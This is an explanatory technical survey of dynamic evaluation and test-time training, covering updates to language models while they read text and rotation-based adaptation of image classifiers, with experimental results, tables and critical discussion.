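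Researchers have often regarded dynamic evaluation as extra training on the test text, which would make comparisons with static models unfair. Krause replied that every model of this type uses earlier test words to predict later ones. A static recurrent network does so through its hidden state, and dynamic evaluation also does so through the weights. Neither has access to a word before predicting it. As with Mahoney's compressor, a better score would mean a smaller file.

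This reply holds if the question is how well a whole system predicts a text from what came before, but static and dynamic scores are still not interchangeable. The perplexities of 57.7 and 51.1 come from the same trained network, so the lower one is not evidence of better training. Anyone ranking two networks should score both statically or both dynamically. A dynamic score also depends on the length and order of the test text, so a gain averaged over 244,000 consecutive words is weak evidence of the gain on a user's two-line question. The comparison should also include the gradient computation that dynamic evaluation adds over the entire text.

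The same issue came up in 2026 in Parameter Golf, a contest to predict web text with a model whose weights and code fit in 16 MB. One entry scored each chunk of a document before training on it, and reset after each document. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* lists it among entries that were valid under the rules but needed careful review.

### An English model reading Spanish

Krause and colleagues studied a large distribution shift using a character-prediction network trained on the Hutter Prize data, a file of raw Wikipedia text that is mostly English and contains very little Spanish. On held-out text from that file, dynamic evaluation lowered the network's loss from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character. They then tested it on five million characters of Spanish proceedings from the European Parliament, keeping the settings they had tuned on Wikipedia.

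They averaged the loss at each point over 500 passages of 10,000 characters. In both languages, dynamic evaluation had a clear advantage over the static model after a few hundred characters. The advantage peaked after 2,000 to 3,000 characters on Wikipedia, but on the Spanish text it was much larger and was still growing when the passages ended.

The difference fits the distinction between local and global distributions. The model had already learned the general style of English Wikipedia in training, so the updates could add only the subject and style of the current article, and text from far back soon stopped being useful. In the Spanish text, every segment also carried information about spelling and common words that stayed useful for the rest of the passage. The decay term hindered adaptation to Spanish because it pulled the weights towards values learned mostly from English, but the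 gradients were strong enough to outweigh it.

Even so, the updated model did much worse on Spanish than on Wikipedia, and its average loss never fell below 2 bits per character. A passage of 10,000 characters also allows only 500 updates, too few to show whether the advantage would last through a whole archive of speeches. Krause and colleagues also did not switch back to English afterwards, which would have shown how much the model had forgotten and how quickly decay restored it.

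Both versions continued a Spanish passage for 300 characters. The static model switched almost at once to English with fragments of Wikipedia markup, including a sentence about "a secret act in the world except Cape Town". The updated model kept to something like Spanish until the end. It had learned what Spanish looks like but not how to write it, and it mixed real words and phrases, such as "Señora" and "relevante", with invented ones, such as "montembre" and "procedíns". The updates continued during generation, so the model was training on its own invented words, but 300 characters is only 15 segments, which is too short to show what effect that has.

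### Updating half a percent as many numbers

Updating every weight takes a lot of memory when a computer processes many texts at once, because each text needs its own copy of the network. At four bytes per weight, the character model's 46 million weights take up 184 MB per text.

Krause and colleagues therefore tried a sparse variant that leaves the trained weights alone and updates a small added matrix M, which starts at zero. At each step, M adjusts the hidden state h:

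h′ = h + Mh

They applied the sparse variant to 500 of the network's 2,800 hidden units, so M contained 500 × 500 = 250,000 numbers, about 0.5% of what the full method updates. M takes up 1 MB per text. On the Hutter Prize data, the sparse variant lowered the loss from 1.24 to 1.13 bits per character, about two thirds of the improvement from updating everything. Setting M to zero restores the trained model exactly.

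The memory saving addresses only part of the practical difficulty, because every segment still requires a gradient computation. According to *Dynamic Evaluation*, a page on Gwern.net, the method later fell out of fashion because developers preferred models that were simple to deploy and could serve many requests quickly.

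## Dynamic evaluation of transformers (2019 to 2026)

The recurrent networks in the earlier experiments had to fit all the preceding text into a hidden state of fixed size, and updating their weights may simply have made up for that. A *transformer*, the kind of network behind present language models, instead stores a record of every recent token (a word or piece of a word), up to a limit called its *context window*. Its *attention* layers compare the current position with the stored tokens and draw most on those that match best. If "Gambia" occurred 800 words ago, the network can copy it without any change to its weights. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* that if transformers could already adapt fully to recent text, updating their weights should bring little or no advantage.

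They tested dynamic evaluation on Transformer-XL, which processes text in segments and lets each segment attend to stored results from earlier ones. In the character-level tests, it could attend to the previous 3,800 characters. They downloaded trained networks and took one gradient step per segment, using either plain gradient descent or the 2018 update rule.

| Test text | Measure | Static | Plain steps | 2018 rule |
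|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Perplexity | 18.1 | 17.0 | 16.4 |
| enwik8 (the Hutter Prize data) | Bits per character | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.940 |
| text8 (the same, letters and spaces only) | Bits per character | 1.085 | 1.042 | 1.038 |

The Transformer-XL paper reported a perplexity of 18.3 on WikiText-103. Krause and colleagues got 18.1 when they ran the static network themselves, and dynamic evaluation lowered that by about 9%.

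Dynamic evaluation still improved transformers, but by less than it had improved recurrent networks. On enwik8, it lowered Transformer-XL's loss by only 0.05 bits per character, compared with 0.16 for an older recurrent network. Attention apparently captures some, but not all, of what the updates had supplied. Decaying the weights back towards their trained values also mattered less. On WikiText-103, it brought no noticeable benefit on validation text, so the decay rate was set to zero.

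### Text newer than the training data

The Wikipedia tests involved almost no distribution shift, but in practice people use language models on text written after the training data ended. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much this worsens prediction. For each of three text collections, they trained one Transformer-XL on documents up to September 2017 and a control on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other documents from 2018 and 2019. The outdated network's perplexity was 6% to 16% higher than the control's, and the gap widened month by month. Making the network 60% larger did not slow the widening.

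They then ran the outdated network through the test documents in order of publication, updating it along the way and never resetting it.

| Perplexity, 2018–2019 | WMT news | Larger news collection | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 21.11 | 18.38 | 21.38 |
| Outdated, static | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| Outdated, updated | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |

Updating recovered about a fifth of the gap on both news collections. On the abstracts, it recovered more than the whole gap, and the network overtook the control after about a week's worth of documents. These shares may be too high because the control was not updated, and updating could help any network, however recent its training data.

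The largest gains were on 287 words that had become much more common since training, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. Updating lowered the perplexity of these words at their first appearance in a news document from 695 to 357. The model could not have copied a word from earlier in the same document at that point, so the gain must have come from updates on earlier documents.

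Lazaridou and colleagues also tried updating only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output regardless of the input. These make up 198,000 of the network's 287 million weights. On WMT news, updating them alone worked as well as updating every weight, and on the abstracts it gave almost 90% of the gain. Bias terms can make some words more likely everywhere but can store few separate facts, so much of the benefit seems to come from a general shift in vocabulary and style.

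The updates also caused forgetting. Lazaridou and colleagues tested the updated network on text from 2007 to 2017, and it did worse than the static one, with a wider gap for earlier years. They drew this older text from the network's original training data, so part of the decline may reflect the loss of memorized details from particular articles. Their update rule also had no term pulling the weights back towards their trained values.

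Training on new text doesn't always displace old knowledge. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, used ordinary large-scale training to continue six open models on web pages collected after their original data ended. Five of the six improved even on questions about older events, probably because the new data repeated much of the old material. Between 60% and 70% of its web addresses had appeared in earlier collections. A stream of novels or news stories contains far less repetition. Even the model that improved most lost its correct answers to 9.3% of the true-or-false questions about older events, while gaining correct answers to 26.0%.

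Language models also still perform worse when their training data is outdated. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate model on each year's web text from 2013 onwards. Loss grew with the number of years between the training and test text, and grew faster when the test text was newer.

### One hundred books in a row

In *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024) tested much longer streams. They joined 100 books from PG-19, a collection of books published before 1919, into a single sequence of 11.8 million tokens. Their transformers had first trained on web text and then on other PG-19 books. During the test, a network usually took one gradient step after every 128 tokens and could attend to the previous 2,048 tokens.

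| | Loss per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 2.26 | 9.6 |
| Updated continuously | 2.23 | 9.3 |
| Updated, with a reset at the start of each book | 2.20 | 9.0 |

The losses are measured in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. By these figures, the reset doubles the gain. The total losses that Rannen-Triki and colleagues report suggest a somewhat smaller difference. Continuous updating saved 0.35 million nats over the whole stream, and updating with resets saved 0.53 million, about 50% more.

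The continuously updated network often did worse than the static one at the start of a new book, because its weights were still fitted to the previous books. Mikolov and colleagues suspected the same problem in 2010 with their disconnected newspaper sentences. Resetting the weights removes the leftover adaptation, but the network still has to learn each book from the start, and it often needed several thousand tokens to gain a clear advantage.

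Continuous updating started badly, but a book is long enough for later gains to outweigh a bad start, and it still beat the static network over the whole stream, after about 92,000 updates. This is good evidence that training on the true next token can continue for a long time without collapse, but weaker evidence about a stream that changes subject every few hundred tokens, where the gains might never outweigh the early harm.

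The experiment made updating look easier than it would be in practice. Rannen-Triki and colleagues reported the best of the four learning rates they tried, and they marked where each book began, leaving automatic detection of good reset points to future work. They also compared only a full reset with no reset, and did not try the 2018 rule's gradual pull back toward the original weights, which needs no boundary markers.

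### When updating beats a longer context

Updating and attention both let a network use earlier text, and both require computation. Rannen-Triki and colleagues therefore compared networks that could attend to 512 tokens with networks that could attend to 2,048. They varied how often each network updated so they could compare losses at the same total computation.

Whether a short context with updates beat a longer context depended on the distribution shift. When the network had trained only on web text, the short context with updates gave lower loss for the same amount of computation. After training on 10,000 old books, the longer context did better. This makes sense because a network that has never specialized in old books can improve on every page by learning their spelling and phrasing, which stay useful for the whole stream. Once it knows the style, the remaining useful information is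 mostly details of the current book, which attention can look up exactly.

Updating still helped after this training. Its advantage over a static network shrank as the number of training books grew, then levelled off above zero.

The benefit also grows as a book gets longer. In *With Greater Text Comes Greater Necessity*, Wang, DM and Cai (2024) trained a small set of added weights, leaving the original weights unchanged, and discarded the added weights after each book. On 40 long books, this lowered the perplexity of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, by 3.4% over the first 100,000 tokens and by 9.1% between 300,000 and 500,000. Past 500,000 tokens the reduction was 13.2%, but few of the books are that long. The static model's perplexity there was only 4.6, less than half the average, so these books are probably unusually repetitive.

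Updating helped a long-context version of the model, which the researchers limited to 24,000 tokens, almost as much as it helped the original with its 4,000-token window (an average gain of 5.0%, against 5.9%). Without updates, both versions had an average perplexity of 9.81, so the extra context evidently did not provide the benefit that updating did.

### Current open models

Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, applied a deliberately simple form of dynamic evaluation to recent open models. Each model could attend to 2,048 tokens. It predicted a chunk of 128 tokens and then took one plain gradient step, which changed one weight matrix in each of the last quarter of its layers. Saka reset the weights for each document and chose the best learning rate for each model. On PG-19 books, the results split by type of attention:

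| Model | Attention | Books | Fall in loss (nats per token) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Softmax | 98 | 0.216 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.227 | 8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Softmax | 20 | 0.145 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hybrid | 20 | 0.012 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Hybrid | 10 | 0.019 | 0.8% |

*Softmax attention*, the standard kind described above, keeps a record of each token. The hybrids use *linear attention*, which requires less computation, in three of every four layers.

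The gains for the softmax models are large. A fall of 0.216 nats lowers perplexity by 19%, about twice the improvement for Transformer-XL in 2019. Distribution shift probably explains much of the gain, since these general-purpose models had no special preparation for old books. How early the gain appeared is consistent with this. Dynamic evaluation was already helping Qwen3-1.7B, on average, in the first tenth of a book, after at most about 25 updates, whereas the networks trained on old books often needed thousands of tokens to benefit.

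Saka also tested the static Qwen3-1.7B with a context of 32,000 tokens, enough to hold each excerpt in full. The longer context lowered the loss only from 3.093 to 3.091, while updating the model with the short context lowered it to 2.922. These results come from one small model tested on novels, and a model that makes better use of distant text might gain more from the longer context.

### Why linear attention leaves less to gain

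Instead of keeping a record of every token, a linear-attention layer keeps one matrix S of fixed size. Each token produces a key k, which acts as an address, and a value v, the content to store there. The layers in Saka's hybrids update S by a version of the *delta rule*:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

The matrix S currently returns Sk for the key k, so its error is v − Sk. The rule corrects a fraction of this error, set by β. This update is exactly a gradient step on the loss ½‖v − Sk‖² with learning rate β. If S, k and v are single numbers, with S = 3, k = 1, v = 2 and β = 0.1, the new S is 2.9, the same step as in the one-weight example at the start of this article. So even with its trained weights fixed, the hybrid already updates part of its internal state by gradient descent at every token. Saka argues that this state has already adapted to the document, so a further gradient step on the weights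 adds little.

Saka's explanation has some theoretical support. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) showed that a broad class of layers that use gradient steps at test time to learn to link keys to values can be rewritten as linear attention. But dynamic evaluation trains the model to predict the next token rather than stored values, so the result makes the explanation plausible without proving it.

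The experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Saka treats Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B as a matched pair, but they come from different releases and may differ in their training as well as their attention. Qwen3.5-4B, the hybrid, was also more sensitive to updating. At the learning rate that suited Qwen3-4B, the hybrid's weights moved five times as far, and it did worse than its static version on all 12 books tested. A cleaner test would train two networks that differ only in their attention layers on the same text.

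### A learning rate that ruined a model

Saka also tested diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The program hides a random fraction t of the tokens in each chunk and multiplies the loss by 1/t, which produces much larger gradients. For example, when it hides 5% of the tokens, it multiplies the loss by 20.

Steps that are too large can make a model diverge even when the text supplies the correct answers. Nemotron-Diffusion-8B diverged on its first book at the learning rate that had suited the Qwen3 models. Its loss rose from 9.3 to 41.6, and the updated weights moved by 11%, compared with about 0.2% in the successful runs. The excerpt allowed only about 64 updates, so a reset at the next book would have come too late. With a learning rate about 30 times lower and a cap on the size of each step, the same model improved on all ten books,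 by 8% on average. A second diffusion model, also with a reduced rate and capped steps, improved by 20%.

### Better prediction without better retrieval

If updates stored the content of a document, a model could answer questions about passages that had left its context window. Saka tested this under three conditions: the whole document in context, only the last 2,048 tokens, and the last 2,048 tokens after the model had updated on the whole document. RULER tests whether a model can retrieve items planted in a long text, and BABILong tests whether it can answer questions about facts scattered through one.

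| Test | Model | Whole document | Last part only | Last part, after updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 87% | 40% | 38% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 23% | 23% |

The updates recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, either here or in Saka's tests with legal documents. The Qwen3-4B results matter more because updating barely changed the hybrid Qwen3.8-27B's predictions.

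Saka concludes that a gradient step on the late layers shifts the output towards the document's vocabulary, names, formatting and tone. This improves the prediction of every later token, but answering a question requires a link between a specific cue and a specific answer. For example, updates can make "Novichok" more probable in a news story without enabling the model to answer who was poisoned with it. Results from updating the bias terms of the 2021 networks supported the same conclusion.

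Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, had already found that ordinary updating on a stream of documents barely improved a model's answers to questions about them. They suggested that the loss gives too much weight to uninformative words. In "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest…", the name is the new information, but a slightly outdated model may already assign it a fairly high probability. "Reports" is hard to predict because almost any word can begin a sentence, so it produces a larger gradient even though it teaches the model nothing. When they trained a second, small model to give informative words more weight during updating, the updated models answered more questions correctly.

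The amount of training also matters. Saka's model took one step per 512 tokens in these tests, or only eight steps for a 4,000-token document. In *ETT*, Zahirnia, Golpayegani and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models on each input for ten passes before asking them about it, then reset them. The average score on LongBench, a set of 21 tasks on long texts, rose from 9.6 to 12.6 for GPT-Large and from 15.0 to 18.3 for Phi-2. More training can evidently store something useful, but the scores stayed low, and the average doesn't separate retrieval from tasks that need only the gist. Training a model in advance to benefit from its own updates doesn't necessarily help it retrieve details. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained one this way in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, and it found a planted pass-key in 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, against 99% for full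 attention.

### Writing facts into the weights

Saka also tried to store individual facts by training on them repeatedly, but this mostly taught the models to complete a particular pattern of text. One step on a new fact did not improve Qwen3-4B's recall of it. After 20 steps, the model completed the original wording every time but answered only 50% of rephrased questions. Qwen3.8-27B answered 78% of rephrased questions in the plain question-and-answer layout used in training, but 30% in a chat layout. With the fact in the prompt, it answered 80% in the chat layout.

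It also damaged other abilities. After Saka wrote 30 facts into Qwen3-4B one after another, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 of the 38 lost points came from answers that left out the required answer marker. The other 14 were still lost under more lenient grading, so the model's reasoning had also suffered. With a learning rate one fifth as high, the score still fell by 36 points, and the model stored fewer than half as many facts. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed, so testing on MMLU alone would not have revealed the damage.

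This training was harsher than ordinary dynamic evaluation. The model took 600 steps on 30 short sentences without a reset, and its weights moved more than twice as far as they did over a book. The losses therefore show that storing facts through repeated next-token training can harm a model, but they don't measure the harm from dynamic evaluation on a single document.

The form of the training text greatly affects how well a model retains earlier facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained the same model, Qwen3-4B, on 20 invented facts, one at a time. When they trained on repeated statements of each fact, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, including questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%. Retention depended on how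 they trained the later facts, because varied examples of those facts protected an earlier one even if the model had learned it by repetition.

Training on a fact could also have a lasting effect after the model stopped answering questions about it correctly. O'Neill and colleagues examined facts that the model had learned by repetition but that the final model got wrong on every question. Training on such a fact had raised the probability of a sentence stating it, and typically 69% of that increase remained in the final model.

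## Test-time training by predicting image rotation (2020)

Sun and colleagues updated an image classifier during use by having a program rotate each test image and training the classifier to predict the angle. They trained it only on this task at that stage because test images come without class labels.

### One network with two branches

The network is Y-shaped. Its early layers form a shared feature extractor, with weights θ_e, and two branches read the extractor's output. The main branch, with weights θ_m, predicts the object's class. The auxiliary branch, with weights θ_s, predicts which of the four angles the image was rotated by. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used a 26-layer network that forks after the second of its three groups of layers. For ImageNet, they used an 18-layer network that forks after the third of its four groups.

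The original training minimizes the sum of the two losses over n labelled images:

(1/n) Σ [ l_m(x_i, y_i; θ_e, θ_m) + l_s(x_i; θ_e, θ_s) ]

Here x_i is an image, y_i is its class, l_m is the loss on the class and l_s is the loss on the angle. Both losses depend on θ_e, so the extractor has to learn features that both branches can use.

For each test image, the program then does the following:

1. It makes a batch of randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the image and turns them by various angles.
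2. It takes a gradient step on the rotation loss, which changes the feature extractor.
3. It repeats this with fresh copies until it has taken ten steps.
4. It classifies the image using the updated extractor and the unchanged main branch.
5. It discards the changes and restores the trained weights.

This is the standard, episodic version. The online version takes only one step per image and starts each image from the weights updated on the previous one. Both use a learning rate of 0.001, the same as at the end of the original training.

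Batch normalization is poorly suited to this procedure because a batch of copies of one image gives inaccurate estimates of each feature's mean and variance. Sun and colleagues instead used *group normalization*, which computes these statistics within each image. When they tried batch normalization, the episodic version still helped, but the online version did not work. They attributed this to the inaccurate statistics, which do more damage over thousands of steps.

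### When a rotation step helps classification

Let g_m be the gradient of the main loss with respect to the shared weights, and g_s the gradient of the rotation loss. A small gradient descent step of size η on the rotation loss changes the main loss by about −η g_m · g_s. The step lowers the main loss if the inner product is positive, i.e. if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. The same approximation describes how a step on one passage of text changes the loss on another.

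The approximation gets worse as the step gets larger. To limit the error, suppose the main loss is *β-smooth*, which means that its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance the weights move. Then

l_m(θ − ηg_s) ≤ l_m(θ) − η g_m · g_s + (β/2) η² ‖g_s‖²

The middle term is the gain and the last is the most that curvature can take away. The gain grows with η but the possible damage grows with η², so the gain is larger when the step is small enough. The main loss is certain to fall if g_m · g_s is positive and

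η < 2 (g_m · g_s) / (β ‖g_s‖²)

For example, suppose there are two shared weights and the main loss is ½(a² + b²), where a and b are the weights' distances from their best values. This loss has β = 1. If a = 3 and b = 1, the loss is 5 and its gradient is (3, 1). If the rotation gradient is (1, −1), a small step moves the first weight closer to its best value and the second further away. The inner product is 3 − 1 = 2, and the limit on η is also 2.

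| Step size η | New a | New b | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

If the rotation gradient were (−1, 1) instead, the inner product would be −2 and every step would raise the main loss.

Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes that the main loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and β-smooth, and that neither gradient is ever longer than some bound G. Under these assumptions, one step with the same step size, η = ε/(βG²), lowers the main loss on every image for which the inner product exceeds a positive number ε. Their proof uses convexity, which the losses of real networks lack, but the inequality above gives a reduction of at least ε²/(2βG²) at this step size without it.

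The theorem is also hard to apply because nobody knows β for a real network, and computing g_m requires the true class, so nobody can check the condition at test time. The guarantee covers only one gradient step, whereas the episodic version takes ten and the online version takes thousands. After the first step, the gradients may no longer point in similar directions.

To check the idea on a real network, Sun and colleagues used the true labels to compute the average inner product for each of the 75 corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test set, and compared it with the improvement in test error. The correlation was 0.93 for the episodic version and 0.89 for the online one. This strongly supports the idea, but the severity of the corruption may explain part of the correlation. Heavier corruption tends to raise both losses and lengthen both gradients, which increases the inner product even if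 the gradients' directions stay the same. It also leaves more errors to correct.

The condition doesn't identify which auxiliary tasks will satisfy it. Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, called the explanation "intuitive but shallow" for this reason, although Sun had helped to propose it. Developers can still measure alignment on labelled training data before choosing a task. Truong, Lazovik and Degeler (2026), in *T3R*, did this for networks that process graphs, such as maps of water pipes. They measured the cosine of the angle between gradients, which doesn't depend on their lengths, and favoured the auxiliary task with the highest positive cosine.

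### Results on corrupted images

Training on the rotation task can improve a classifier even if it is never updated at test time. The fair baseline is therefore the jointly trained network without updates, rather than a network trained only to recognize objects. The table gives accuracy on the original test images and average accuracy over the 15 corruption types at the highest severity.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
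|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on classes only, static | 91.1% | 65.4% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| Trained on both tasks, static | 91.9% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 14.4% |
| Updated, episodic | 92.1% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 16.4% |
| Updated, online | 91.8% | 79.6% | 68.8% | 33.7% |

Ten steps on a single image raised accuracy by about two points on both corrupted sets. Keeping the updates from one image to the next raised it far more, even though this online version took only one step per image. Thousands of noisy photographs contain much more information about the noise than one does. On ImageNet-C, accuracy had risen substantially after 10,000 images and was still rising near the end of the 50,000.

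The gains varied by corruption type. Online accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 2.1% to 26.3% under Gaussian noise and from 17.0% to 47.6% in fog. Under frosted-glass blur, accuracy did not improve after 50,000 updates, going from 6.7% to 6.6%.

These streams suited online updating. Each contained one corruption at constant strength, so whatever the network learned about the corruption from one image applied to all later ones. Sun and colleagues also shuffled the images, so every stretch contained a mixture of classes.

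They relaxed one of these conditions by gradually increasing the noise from the lowest severity to the highest over the CIFAR-10 test set, separately for three types of noise. Errors increased for every method, but more slowly for the online version than for the static jointly trained network. Updates can therefore keep up with a shift that grows smoothly in one direction. The experiment did not include an abrupt change or a return to clean images.

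The method also helped with the subtler shift in CIFAR-10.1, a later test set that people find no harder than the original. Joint training lowered the error from 17.4% to 16.7%, and episodic updates lowered it to 15.9%. The set has only 2,000 images, so the improvement from episodic updates is about 16 images.

### Video frames and objects with no right way up

Sun and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on video frames from seven classes, which they shrank to the size of CIFAR-10 images. Average accuracy was 41.4% for the network trained only to classify, 42.4% for the static jointly trained network and 45.2% with episodic updates. Online updates added another 0.2 points.

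| Class | Trained on classes only | Trained on both tasks, static | Updated, episodic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 14.7% | 15.5% | 21.6% |
| Ship | 66.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Cat | 52.0% | 52.0% | 54.7% |
| Bird | 35.8% | 36.7% | 39.2% |
| Horse | 42.0% | 44.0% | 46.0% |
| Airplane | 67.9% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Car | 42.6% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

"Dog" and "ship" gained most from the updates, while "airplane" gained nothing. This fits the earlier point that airplane frames often made the rotation task ambiguous or trivial. The ship result is weak evidence, however, because its percentages are consistent with a class of only nine frames, in which case the whole gain would be one frame. "Car" did not gain either, which needs another explanation because cars have a right way up.

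Gandelsman and colleagues later tested the limit more directly. They searched ImageNet for classes that a standard network recognized almost equally well after a quarter turn. One was the chiton, a flat shellfish that people usually photograph from above. Across four corruption types with 50 chiton images each, rotation training reduced the number of correct answers by eight. Accuracy fell overall for four of the five classes they examined.

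A rotation task can fail by being too easy or too hard. In an outdoor scene, the network may infer the angle from the horizon without using the object. In a view from above, nothing may indicate the angle, so the network can reduce its loss only by memorizing arbitrary answers. In both cases, the task does little to make the extractor learn features that separate one class from another.

### Whether forgetting is harmless

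Sun and colleagues suggested that in their setting "forgetting is not harmful and perhaps should even be taken advantage of". They based this on comparing their online version with a domain-adaptation method that also uses rotation. That method trained on the original labelled images and the whole unlabelled test set, so it always had more information than the online version. The online version still did better on 13 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, with an average error of 20.4% against 22.6%.

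Sun et al. reasoned that domain adaptation has to find features that suit both clean and corrupted images, whereas the online network can forget features that only clean images need. The explanation is sensible, but the two methods also differ in how they train, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting.

The test also could not reveal any harm from forgetting, because each stream kept a single corruption to the end. A network that had adapted to heavy noise never had to classify clean photographs again. The online version kept its accuracy on a stream of clean images, but it started that stream with its original trained weights. The result shows that unnecessary updates did little damage, but not how well the network would recognize clean images after thousands of noisy ones.

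Sun and colleagues gave two further reasons not to worry about forgetting. First, the network has already classified the earlier test images, and it will adapt again to any that return. That holds for a single image, but one step may not undo thousands of steps towards a different corruption. Second, they argued that forgetting the training set has minimal effect because the original training covered both tasks. Joint training gives the network a good starting point, but nothing in the later updates preserves its ability to classify. These updates change the features but not the main branch, which was trained on the old features.

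### Features that move away from the classifier

Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) diagnosed this mismatch in *TTT++*. After a large distribution shift, the rotation loss can fall while the features move to a region that the main branch cannot use, which makes the network worse at the main task.

Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The main task was to tell which crescent a point belonged to, and the auxiliary task was to tell which side of a straight line it lay on. A small network learned both tasks with over 99% accuracy. They then shifted and rotated the points in 150 different ways. Test-time training worked well after mild shifts, but its benefit shrank quickly as the shifts grew. In one severe case, it moved the network's boundary between the crescents further from the correct position.

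They also worked out what happens if a network trains on the auxiliary task for so long that its features say nothing about the class beyond what the auxiliary label says. If the overall distribution of the features still matches training, accuracy on the main task is

accuracy = Σ_s P(s) Σ_c P(c | s)²

where s is an auxiliary label and c is a class. Suppose there are two classes, and each auxiliary label makes one of them 90% probable. Accuracy is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A rotation angle is much worse, because the program chooses it without regard to the class. With ten equally common classes, every P(c | s) is 0.1 and accuracy falls to 10%, the same as guessing. This is an extreme case that ten steps and a reset are unlikely to reach, but it shows that nothing in the rotation loss itself protects the ability to classify.

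Their repair keeps the features close to the distribution that the main branch knows. After the original training, the program stores the mean μ and the covariance matrix C of the training features, where C records how features vary together. During use, it computes the same statistics, μ′ and C′, on test images and adds a penalty to the auxiliary loss:

L = l_s + λ ( ‖μ − μ′‖² + ‖C − C′‖² )

The full method also applies this penalty to the auxiliary branch's output. With many classes, a small batch gives poor estimates, so the program also stores a queue of features from recent batches. On foggy images from CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10-C, feature matching with batches of 64 gave an error of 40.3%. A queue of 16 such batches lowered it to 36.0%.

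Liu and colleagues also replaced rotation with a *contrastive* task, in which the network learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for copies of different images. They tested each change in a 50-layer network that updated on batches of 256 images. The table gives error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
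| Static | 29.1% | 61.2% | 12.1% |
| Re-estimated normalization statistics | 15.7% | 43.3% | 14.1% |
| Rotation task | 14.3% | 40.4% | 11.0% |
| Feature matching only | 11.9% | 35.8% | 12.1% |
| Contrastive task only | 10.7% | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| Contrastive task and feature matching | 9.8% | 34.1% | 9.5% |

Rotation training improved on the static network in all three tests, so these averages do not show the harm seen in the crescent example. But on the corrupted images, it did only slightly better than re-estimating the normalization statistics, which needs no auxiliary task. Tent also needs no auxiliary task, and it reached 12.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Each of the two changes in TTT++ helped on its own, and using both worked best.

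The repair requires developers to distribute the stored statistics along with the weights, and matching them makes sense only if the test images contain the classes in roughly the same proportions as the training images. If a test stream contained only dogs, its features should differ from the training average, but the penalty would pull them back toward that average.

TTT++ can also do worse than a static classifier on images that the classifier already handles well. Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025) found in *CTA* that it raised average accuracy on the most severe CIFAR-10-C images from 66.0% to 81.5%, but lowered it from 90.9% to 86.0% with defocus blur and from 92.4% to 88.9% with zoom blur. The static network had not trained on the auxiliary task, so some of the drop may come from joint training rather than from test-time updates. Barbeau and colleagues argued that the two tasks can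 interfere during joint training. They trained a separate network for each task and then aligned the networks' features, which gave 87.4% on average and beat the static network on all 15 corruptions.

Training on two tasks together does not guarantee that updates on one will help the other. *MT3* (2021) combined classification with a task that, like the contrastive one, trains the network to match the features of two altered copies of an image. Before any update, the network was 7.3 points more accurate than Sun and colleagues' jointly trained one, but updating it on a test image lowered its average accuracy by 0.5 points, and taking ten steps lowered it further.

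### Reconstructing hidden patches

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced rotation prediction with masked autoencoding, which doesn't depend on images having a correct upright orientation. A *masked autoencoder* divides an image into patches, hides most of them and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. An encoder turns the visible patches into features, and a decoder uses the features to reconstruct the hidden patches. The loss is the average squared difference between the reconstructed and the real pixels.

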